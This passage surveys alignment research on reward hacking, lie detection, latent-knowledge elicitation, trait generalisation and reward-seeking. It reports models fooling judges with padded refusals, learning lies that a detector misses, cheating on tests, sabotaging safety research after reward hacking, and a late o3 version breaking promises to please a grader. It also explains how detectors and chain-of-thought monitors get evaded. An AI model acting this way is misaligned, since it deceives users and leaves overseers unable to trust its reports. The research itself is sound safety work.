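But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to mislead the gold model as well. One, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, refused ordinary requests and surrounded its refusals with text that misled the gold model into rating them highly. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. Rewriting the gold model's instructions to warn against this didn't help. The strategy also worked on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where the model won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against a much stronger model.

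The reasoning judges had been trained to imitate the gold model's reasoning, which may be why a trick that worked on them also worked on the gold model. Training on judges that had learned to reason without this imitation led to the familiar collapse instead. Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict these outcomes. On a fixed set of answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason agreed with the gold model slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did, yet training on the 14-billion-parameter judge led to a visible collapse and training on the 4-billion-parameter judge led to a hidden one.

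## Experiments on consistency and lie detection as substitutes for honesty

A model's answers are harder to judge when the model has information that the judge lacks. Having information here means only that the model's internal activity contains it and the model's predictions depend on it. An alternative to judging the answers is to get the model to report this information. Developers can reward true reports on questions they can check. For all other questions, they need a substitute for honesty that they can measure without knowing the correct answers.

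### The translator and the simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. It predicts what the security camera will show for each possible series of actions and chooses actions whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the system has to take the tampering into account, so it contains information that people need and can't get from the video.

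The developers could train an extra output, called the reporter, that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers. But two different kinds of reporter would get all those answers right. A direct translator reports in human terms what the system has inferred about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person who saw the video would believe, which resembles reward-seeking. Their answers differ only when a person would be fooled, and the training data contain no such scenes because nobody could label them correctly. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

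Someone who secretly tampers with the camera can correctly label scenes that fool other people, and AI assistants could help that person understand more. With these better labels, the bad reporter would have to simulate the best-informed person available, but it would still be wrong about any tampering that this person could not understand.

Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for an intermediate property that would favour the translator even when both reporters give the same answers in training. For each candidate property, they tried to describe a case where it would favour the simulator instead.

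One candidate is simplicity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the system's terms. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the definitions get longer as the system's way of representing the world becomes less like ours, until the simulator is the simpler of the two. If the system represents a room as atoms, for example, counting the people in it takes a long chain of definitions.

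Selecting for speed might favour the translator because the system has already worked out where the diamond is, whereas a simulator has to reason from the video again. But the time a simulator needs depends only on the human reasoning it reproduces, so if the training questions are easy for people and the system's internal state is enormous, looking up the answer may take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive than the earlier ones, because training questions that require harder reasoning might give the translator a lasting advantage.

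*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising a reporter for waiting until the system has finished predicting the video. A reporter that translates what the system knows can answer as soon as the system has worked out what happens to the diamond. But if a robber first makes sure the camera will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it, the system can predict what people will believe before it can predict whether the diamond is stolen. The penalty then favours a reporter that simulates what people will believe.

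Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many scenes. A simulator would report tampering in a scene where it is obvious but not in an almost identical scene where it is hidden, and people might notice the discrepancy. However, a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the checks people can apply. How hard this is depends mostly on the checks, so with a complex enough system it may be easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive.

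The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could satisfy this too, by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video.

These counterexamples all concern the worst case, so they show that a property could favour the wrong reporter without showing that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they worried that methods that work on today's systems could fail soon after systems surpass people, leaving little time to find new ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

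### Searching for truth by its consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tested a form of consistency on real language models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". The model reads both, and the researchers record its internal activity. From each record they subtract the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" no longer distinguish the two groups. A probe then turns each record into a probability that the text is true. Training changes only the probe and uses no labels. The loss for one question is

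loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the probe gives to the two texts. The first term is zero if they add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term is there because a probe that always answered 0.5 would also satisfy the first. It is low only if the probe confidently rejects at least one of the texts.

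Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce CCS's accuracy, so CCS was not simply tracking what the model was about to write.

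But the loss does not refer to truth. Suppose a text contains a negative film review and mentions that a character called Alice thinks the review is positive. The two statements to compare are "It is positive" and "It is negative".

| What the probe tracks | Probability of "positive" | Probability of "negative" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
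| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the first two rows, the probabilities add up to 1, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.05², or 0.0025. These two probes have the same loss, so it cannot be used to choose between them, though it is much lower than the third probe's.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, even whether a question has an even number of letters. Both terms of the loss are zero if the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The theorem does not show that a simple probe can do this or that training will find such a probe. The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training method.

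Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they added one of two random words to the end of each film review prompt, CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the probes instead identified the random word with 100% accuracy. When the text gave Alice's opinion and described her as an expert whom everyone copies, the probes predicted her opinion and not the review's. (They may not have represented her opinion as such, since a probe that only checked whether two words in the text matched would give the same results.)

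In a subtler test, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt included a statement that Alice always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, but it did not include her answer to the question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, but did relatively well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

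They also compared CCS with a standard statistical method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the model's internal activity varies most. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. This suggests that both find whatever feature is most prominent in that activity and that the consistency requirement adds little.

More demanding consistency checks might exclude random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would isolate the model's own knowledge. Representing what many people and groups believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can also be consistent. This is a form of the human simulator that researchers can test.

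### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, made a stronger demand. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), labels a whole dataset and looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

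where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. Suppose the dataset consists of four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, there are four possible sets of labels. The set that favours honesty and correct code scores highest, because it fits the model's existing concept of harmlessness. Without the penalty for contradictions, giving every claim the same label can also score well.

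Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long. ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most probable, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, though it does the latter less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

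The table gives accuracies on three tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems, spotting common misconceptions, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers. The reference labels are correct answers in the first two tasks and one human annotator's judgement of each pair in the third.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
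| Misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Helpful and harmless answers | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. But the scores came from another reward model, so this comparison has the same limits as the experiments with gold models.

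ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the data revealed this preference, so ICM did no better than guessing. They conclude that people still have to check whether a model interprets a concept as intended.

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later found that much simpler methods perform nearly as well as ICM. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. A method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap. Much of the benefit apparently comes from showing the model what the task is.

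They also found that the misconceptions test was flawed because its rule for contradictions used the correct labels. The rule required answers to the same question to share a predicted label exactly when they shared a correct one. For example, if the question asks for Europe's biggest city that isn't a capital, and the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all four are wrong, so the rule forces the method to call them all true or all false. A model that recognises one obvious error then labels the other three correctly as well. The 90.9% in the table therefore isn't an entirely unsupervised result.

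Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM itself. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Developers without correct labels would not have known when to stop. When the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on the reference labels improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, but most of the simple unsupervised methods did not improve and some fell to near chance. The researchers did not test ICM on the larger sets.

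Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, a stand-in for ICM that needs less computation, and several related methods under less favourable conditions. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Changing the punctuation of a solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

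Unbalanced data were also a problem. CCS subtracts from each text's activations the average for all texts with the same ending, "Yes" or "No". If every solution in the data is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the subtraction should remove the information about truth along with the information about the ending. CCS did perform much worse on such data, although it did surprisingly well when every solution was incorrect.

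The researchers then tested whether the methods could rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that were at least 99% safe. Guessing puts a random pair in the right order 50% of the time. The only method to exceed 75% was a probe trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 87% with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 67% with one of 8 billion. Christiano and colleagues started from this strategy of training on easy questions and hoping for honest answers to hard ones. It worked quite well here with the larger model but failed some of the other tests.

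Canavan and colleagues also included political claims with no objectively correct answer. The methods labelled these about as confidently as the maths solutions. Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy questions to the training, sometimes helped, but not reliably. In real use, developers might not notice such failures, because they need these methods most where they have no correct labels to check against.

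*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory of when coherence helps. In this account, the most coherent behaviour is the one with the shortest description according to the pretrained model. Favouring it improves accuracy when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generates the data. By the same reasoning, if the model assigns a higher probability to a popular error than to the truth, optimising for coherence will favour the error.

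### Training with a lie detector

Developers need some labelled answers to build a lie detector, but they can then use it on many answers that nobody has checked. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, studied what happens when the detector's outputs influence a model's training.

They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the background. In one example, a log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

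The detector was a probe on a language model's internal activity, trained on correct labels for 5% of the examples. For the other 95%, Cundy and Gleave simulated human labellers who tend to prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these labellers prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as about 5%, which doesn't follow from their rewards.) The best strategy was therefore to tell lies that the detector would miss.

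They mainly trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using two methods. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the labellers' choices scores them. With DPO, the model learns directly from the labelled pairs, without having its own answers scored. The table shows three of the resulting models. The true positive rate is the share of lies that the detector caught during labelling.

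| Training method | True positive rate | Share of the model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to more than 85% when the detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70–75%, and nearly all of these lies passed the detector used in training. With DPO, the share rose gradually as detectors got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

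The GRPO models lied selectively, because lying could earn more than the truth only if they favoured lies that the detector missed. If a detector catches a share t of all lies, a random lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average, which is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever t is above one third. At a true positive rate of 57%, random lies would earn only 0.29 points. GRPO makes selective lying easier to learn because the model gets a score for each answer it tries.

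The strength of the KL penalty mattered a lot when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's true positive rate was about 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies under a weak penalty, and the share of lies fell towards zero as the penalty grew. When the detector's rate was about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. The penalty probably helped because the starting model had already learned to be honest, so the penalty might not protect a model that starts out deceptive.

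A higher true positive rate also means more false alarms. A threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers caught about 68% of lies, while one that wrongly flagged 1% caught about 91%. Cundy and Gleave envisaged an expert reviewing every flagged answer. These reviews cost money, so developers have a financial reason to choose the threshold that flags fewer answers, which is the one that led to dishonest models.

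Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong KL penalty and a separate detector kept for testing. The exact thresholds probably depend on the data. Their models were small, the lies plainly contradicted the background information, and they used the detector on the same kind of data it was trained on. The effect of scale is also unclear, because detectors based on internal activity tend to be more accurate for larger models, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Developers of reasoning models have also been using weaker KL penalties.

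*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a later FAR.AI study that used coding tasks on which models learned to cheat without being told to. Some models again learned to evade the detector, but others became honest when both the KL penalty and the penalty for detected deception were high enough.

### Rewards that agree, conflict or have nothing to do with each other

These results suggest that a detector's effect depends partly on what the rest of the reward encourages. Kaufmann and colleagues apply the same idea to chains of thought. Before training, they classify the reward terms for output and reasoning as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. The table gives their predictions, with invented examples in which the output term rewards code that passes a set of tests.

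| Relation between the two terms | Example of a reward for the reasoning | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Points for explaining the steps that produce working code | Easier |
| Orthogonal | Points for writing in clear English | No change |
| In conflict | A penalty for mentioning a way to cheat, when cheating passes the tests | Harder |

In the last row, a model can avoid the penalty by solving the task honestly or by cheating without mentioning it, so penalising visible signs of misconduct can hide the misconduct without stopping it.

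The experiments that confirmed the prediction for conflicting terms also showed that such terms are difficult to optimise, according to the paper's abstract, as quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* The abstract reports no separate findings for aligned or orthogonal terms, so the claim that those are safe has less support.

The classification also depends on the task. If the tests in the example were good enough that cheating never passed them, the same penalty would no longer conflict with the output reward. Developers can therefore sometimes remove a conflict by improving the output reward, without changing how they treat the reasoning. Cundy and Gleave deliberately created a conflict in their experiments by always rewarding an undetected lie more than the truth. Some of their models still became honest, so a conflict gives a model an incentive to hide misconduct but doesn't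 guarantee that it will learn to.

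## Experiments on whether trained traits carry over to new situations

Lie detectors and consistency checks are meant to measure honesty on questions that nobody can check. Developers can also leave such questions out of training. They reward a trait such as truthfulness where someone can grade it, and hope that the model will show the same trait where no one can. For example, they might reward a chatbot for admitting that a study it cited doesn't exist, which anyone can verify, in the hope that it would also admit that a month of unsupervised research had produced nothing.

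The trait is then an intermediate property, and whether the strategy works depends on what the model learns from the graded cases. The model might become truthful in general, or it might only learn to withdraw doubtful citations.

### Fifteen traits in 5% of the training data

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this strategy at OpenAI. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about serious risks and applying the same standards of fairness to everyone. For these traits, a language model wrote realistic conversations and criteria for a good answer, covering twelve domains such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user is about to publish a blog post about a treatment for Crohn's disease and asks whether a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier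 is real. In a good answer, the assistant withdraws the claim, invents no new citations and sticks to what the user can check.

The researchers then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. They trained the first only on a standard mixture of reinforcement learning data, and for the second they replaced 5% of that mixture with the trait conversations. On new conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.41 and the second 0.61.

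This shows that the training worked, but not that the traits carried over. To test whether they did, Jagadeesh and colleagues used 53 benchmarks that other researchers had developed independently, with different tasks and grading methods. Topics included deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 benchmarks, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

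In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 benchmarks unrelated to health. The table gives four of the results, and higher scores mean better behaviour.

| Benchmark | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Not deceiving in the chain of thought | 59.5% | 66.3% |
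| Questions about alignment | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, but the first is large, and memorising good medical answers seems unlikely to teach a model not to cheat on code. In the reverse test, a model whose trait conversations excluded health and science still improved on tests of health advice.

Jagadeesh and colleagues explain this in terms of personas. A model trained on internet text can imitate many characters, and later training makes one of them dominant. If rewarding careful medical answers favours a generally conscientious character, the model should also become more honest about code.

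If trained traits carry over to new situations, a model that does well on one alignment benchmark should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.11. The strongest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. There seems to be a common factor, but it is weak, so a good score on one benchmark is poor evidence of a good score on another.

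### Other explanations for the gains

To test whether the trait conversations helped simply because they were varied and difficult, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. The trait-trained model improved on seven of ten representative benchmarks, while the other model did not improve significantly on any, so the benefit came from rewarding the traits.

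A model can also score well on many safety tests by refusing to answer. The trait-trained model refused more often than the standard model, in 23.9% of cases versus 13.2% on the alignment benchmarks and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday conversations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 benchmarks. The extra refusals are a real drawback, but they don't account for most of the gains.

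It is harder to rule out that the model had become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the benchmarks were built from real use of OpenAI's products and look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average. The smaller gain could mean that some of the improvement elsewhere depended on recognising a test, or just that real conversations offer fewer opportunities to misbehave.

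The trait-trained model was no less capable than the other, and scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark. These gains make the method attractive to developers, but also suggest that the training changed more than the model's values. For example, a model that checks its work more carefully might reward hack less often and also answer more science questions correctly.

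### Resistance to later pressure, and a replication

Developers also want a good trait to survive attempts to remove it. Jagadeesh and colleagues told both models to act as a bad medical adviser. The standard model's average score on five health and mental health benchmarks fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Telling the models to act as a careful adviser raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait training had not made the model unresponsive to instructions in general.

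They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

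Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the trait-trained one. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the standard 95% of the training might have provided some or all of the protection. They also warn that the same process could entrench undesirable personas, and a fault that developers noticed only after training might then be as hard to remove as a good trait.

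OpenAI did not fully disclose its training environments or data. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce the main results with open models and their own synthetic conversations. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step. The training improved the traits in domains it had not covered, raised scores on alignment benchmarks and made the model more resistant to harmful personas.

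The results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that these models needed better training data and that newer models have less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible. Better data would solve the first problem, but the second would mean that trait training mostly brings a model up to a standard that other models reach without it. Until someone tests these explanations separately, the evidence that traits carry over comes mainly from OpenAI's own models.

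### Misconduct can spread too

The trait experiments were partly a response to the discovery that models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to deceive people or give harmful advice in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to hack rewards can lead models to misbehave in other ways. According to the summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the Anthropic team gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks and then trained them on tasks whose rewards could be hacked. The models reliably learned to exploit the rewards. At about the same point in training, they also began to show other misbehavior, including attempts to sabotage safety research.

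A flawed test for code can therefore cause worse problems than bad code. A model rewarded for cheating on programming tasks may learn that it should cheat, or that it is the kind of system that works against its developers. A developer who looked only at the programming tasks would miss these problems.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result in an open model, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, after tracking both reward hacking and wider misalignment during training. The model became more misaligned in runs without an added training penalty, where it reasoned about the hack before carrying it out. This fits the idea that the spread from hacking to wider misalignment depends on how the model interprets its own cheating, although the penalty may have had other effects.

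Learning to hack one test can also lead a model to hack others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems whose answer-checking programs contain 26 kinds of flaw. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models more often exploited flaws they had not encountered in training, whether or not the researchers asked them to. This is narrower than a spread to sabotage, but it means that fixing the flaws a model has already found may not be enough.

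The most obvious remedy is a reward that the model can't hack. Inoculation prompting instead keeps the same reward and changes the instructions. The developer tells the model to misbehave during training, for example by asking it to pass the tests in any way it can, and leaves this instruction out when the model is used. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, Wichers and colleagues found that models trained this way misbehave less once the instruction is removed. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a similar method reduced the wider misalignment caused by reward hacking.

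With the instruction, a model that cheats is rewarded for doing as it was told rather than for going against its developers' wishes. The result also supports the view that reward hacking causes the wider misconduct, because a coincidence in timing would not explain why changing the instruction reduces that misconduct.

Inoculation prompting is only a partial solution. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that it can still lead to undesirable generalisation. Developers also have to know in advance what kind of misbehaviour the reward encourages, or at least describe it broadly enough to cover whatever the model discovers.

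### Why good behaviour is ambiguous

All these experiments judge models by their behaviour. But a model that does what its developers intend can behave the same way as a reward-seeking model, which chooses its actions by what it believes its grader will reward. Nobody can tell the two apart by their answers as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains that a model can do either without the other. The table is based on his examples.

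| | Behaves as intended | Hacks the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reason about the reward | Simply solves a programming task | Drives a boat in circles to collect points |
| Reasons about the reward | Solves the task because a grader would probably notice cheating | Cheats because cheating would earn a higher reward |

The model in the lower left cell is the hardest to detect. It behaves perfectly, but it would probably cheat if it believed no grader would notice.

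More varied training does not solve this problem as easily as it did in CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few levels was enough because the reward then distinguished the two goals. With reward-seeking, the alternative goal is the reward itself. A competent reward-seeker scores well whenever the grader is correct, and it scores higher than a model that follows the developers' intentions when the grader is wrong.

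Reward-seeking has a disadvantage in training, because the model has to work out what the grader will reward and may guess wrong. But Højmark and colleagues expect further training to reduce such mistakes. They also point out that penalising a reward-seeker for bad behaviour may teach it only what graders reward in that setting, without changing its aim.

This limits what the OpenAI results can show. A model that had learned that graders reward honesty and caution would also do better on most of the 53 benchmarks. Helpfulness rewards on the same conversations produced no such gains, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because those rewards would have taught a reward-seeking model something else about graders. The real-use data are better evidence, but a model might act as if it were being graded there too.

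Researchers can look for reward-seeking in the chain of thought. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data show that a grader rewards even ones. A version of o3 from late in training reasons that it should ignore the user and give an even number. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two versions of the model mentioned graders in about 30% of cases and did what they would reward in about 40%.

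But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, or write about graders without that affecting its choice. Telling a model what the grader prefers and watching its response is also unreliable. When GPT-5.5 faced a conflict between a grader's preference and a user's, it treated the conflict as a test and followed the user, so it may have made the right choice for the wrong reason.

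### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore used training to change what models believe about graders. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that describe the same fictional facts. The documents describe what graders and other authorities prefer, but never how AI models respond. If they described models obeying graders, a model might imitate that behavior.

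The first version of the method changed beliefs about one authority at a time, and it failed because the model used those beliefs to infer what other authorities wanted. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain programming style. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns that graders like a style might use it because it infers that users like it too, which isn't reward-seeking.

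The improved method sets two authorities against each other. It has four steps:

1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Teach the first copy that the grader prefers one option, such as double quotation marks in code, and that users prefer the alternative.
3. Teach the second copy the reverse.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning these preferences, and compare how often they choose each option.

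If R₁ is the share of tasks on which the first copy uses double quotation marks, and R₂ is the share for the second copy, the gap is

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the users. A model that ignores both, or weighs them equally, has a gap of about zero. Each term is the logarithm of the odds, which makes results comparable when one option is already very common or very rare. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is about as large as a rise from 98% to 98.7%.

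Most of the tests used three choices of programming style that have no right answer: which quotation marks to use, which of two ways to build a list, and which of two ways to handle errors. The documents for each set of preferences came to about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), and each copy trained on two sets. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law.

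To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified which authority each version favoured. This check matters because a method that always pointed to the grader would have been wrong about two of the three versions.

They then applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training. The gap changed little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so reinforcement learning had not simply made the model more responsive to whatever the documents described.

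The most alarming result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has explicitly promised to be honest and can complete its task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model learned from the documents that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The gaps are calculated from the rounded percentages.

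| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's odds of breaking the promise were almost 70 times higher when it believed that the grader rewarded completing the task, while the early version's were only about twice as high.

The late version's 87% rate of promise-breaking was about the same before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behavior changed much more when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done. It then became honest, against the supposed wishes of its developers. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two copies removes most of this effect.

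The experiment is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. It does not show that the released o3, which also had safety training, would behave the same way, and it covers only programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader.

Another experiment links reward-seeking to reward hacking. Switching the grader's preference changed behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Training the model to cheat on tests apparently made it respond more to graders' preferences, even when the choice was only between programming styles. This could be one way reward hacking leads to other misconduct.

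### A model without the effect

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of training in which a program checks the model's answers.

Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. The result doesn't contradict the o3 findings, since the models and training runs were different and even o3 showed little of the effect early on. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with the amount of reinforcement learning and with a model's understanding of its situation. Olmo 3 may have had too little of either. The documents may also not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Testing more open models at several stages of training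 would help decide between these explanations.

Olmo did become more likely to mention that it might be in a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only by about three weeks of additional reinforcement learning, and the later version mentioned this roughly twice as often. Earlier work had found that models which mention that they might be in a test look safer than they are. A model can evidently become more aware of tests without becoming measurably more reward-seeking, and either change makes good test results less informative.

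Reward-seeking is also a matter of degree. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that o3 would take control of its own reward if it could. The commenter thinks o3 aims to "solve the task" in certain programming contexts, and that this aim probably doesn't extend far beyond them. The commenter still expects reinforcement learning to become unsafe if the trend continues, for reasons similar to those that would make a pure reward-seeker dangerous.

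### Measuring what training selects for

These disagreements are partly about which traits reinforcement learning favours and why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to identify which pressures increase misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause instead of penalising the symptoms.

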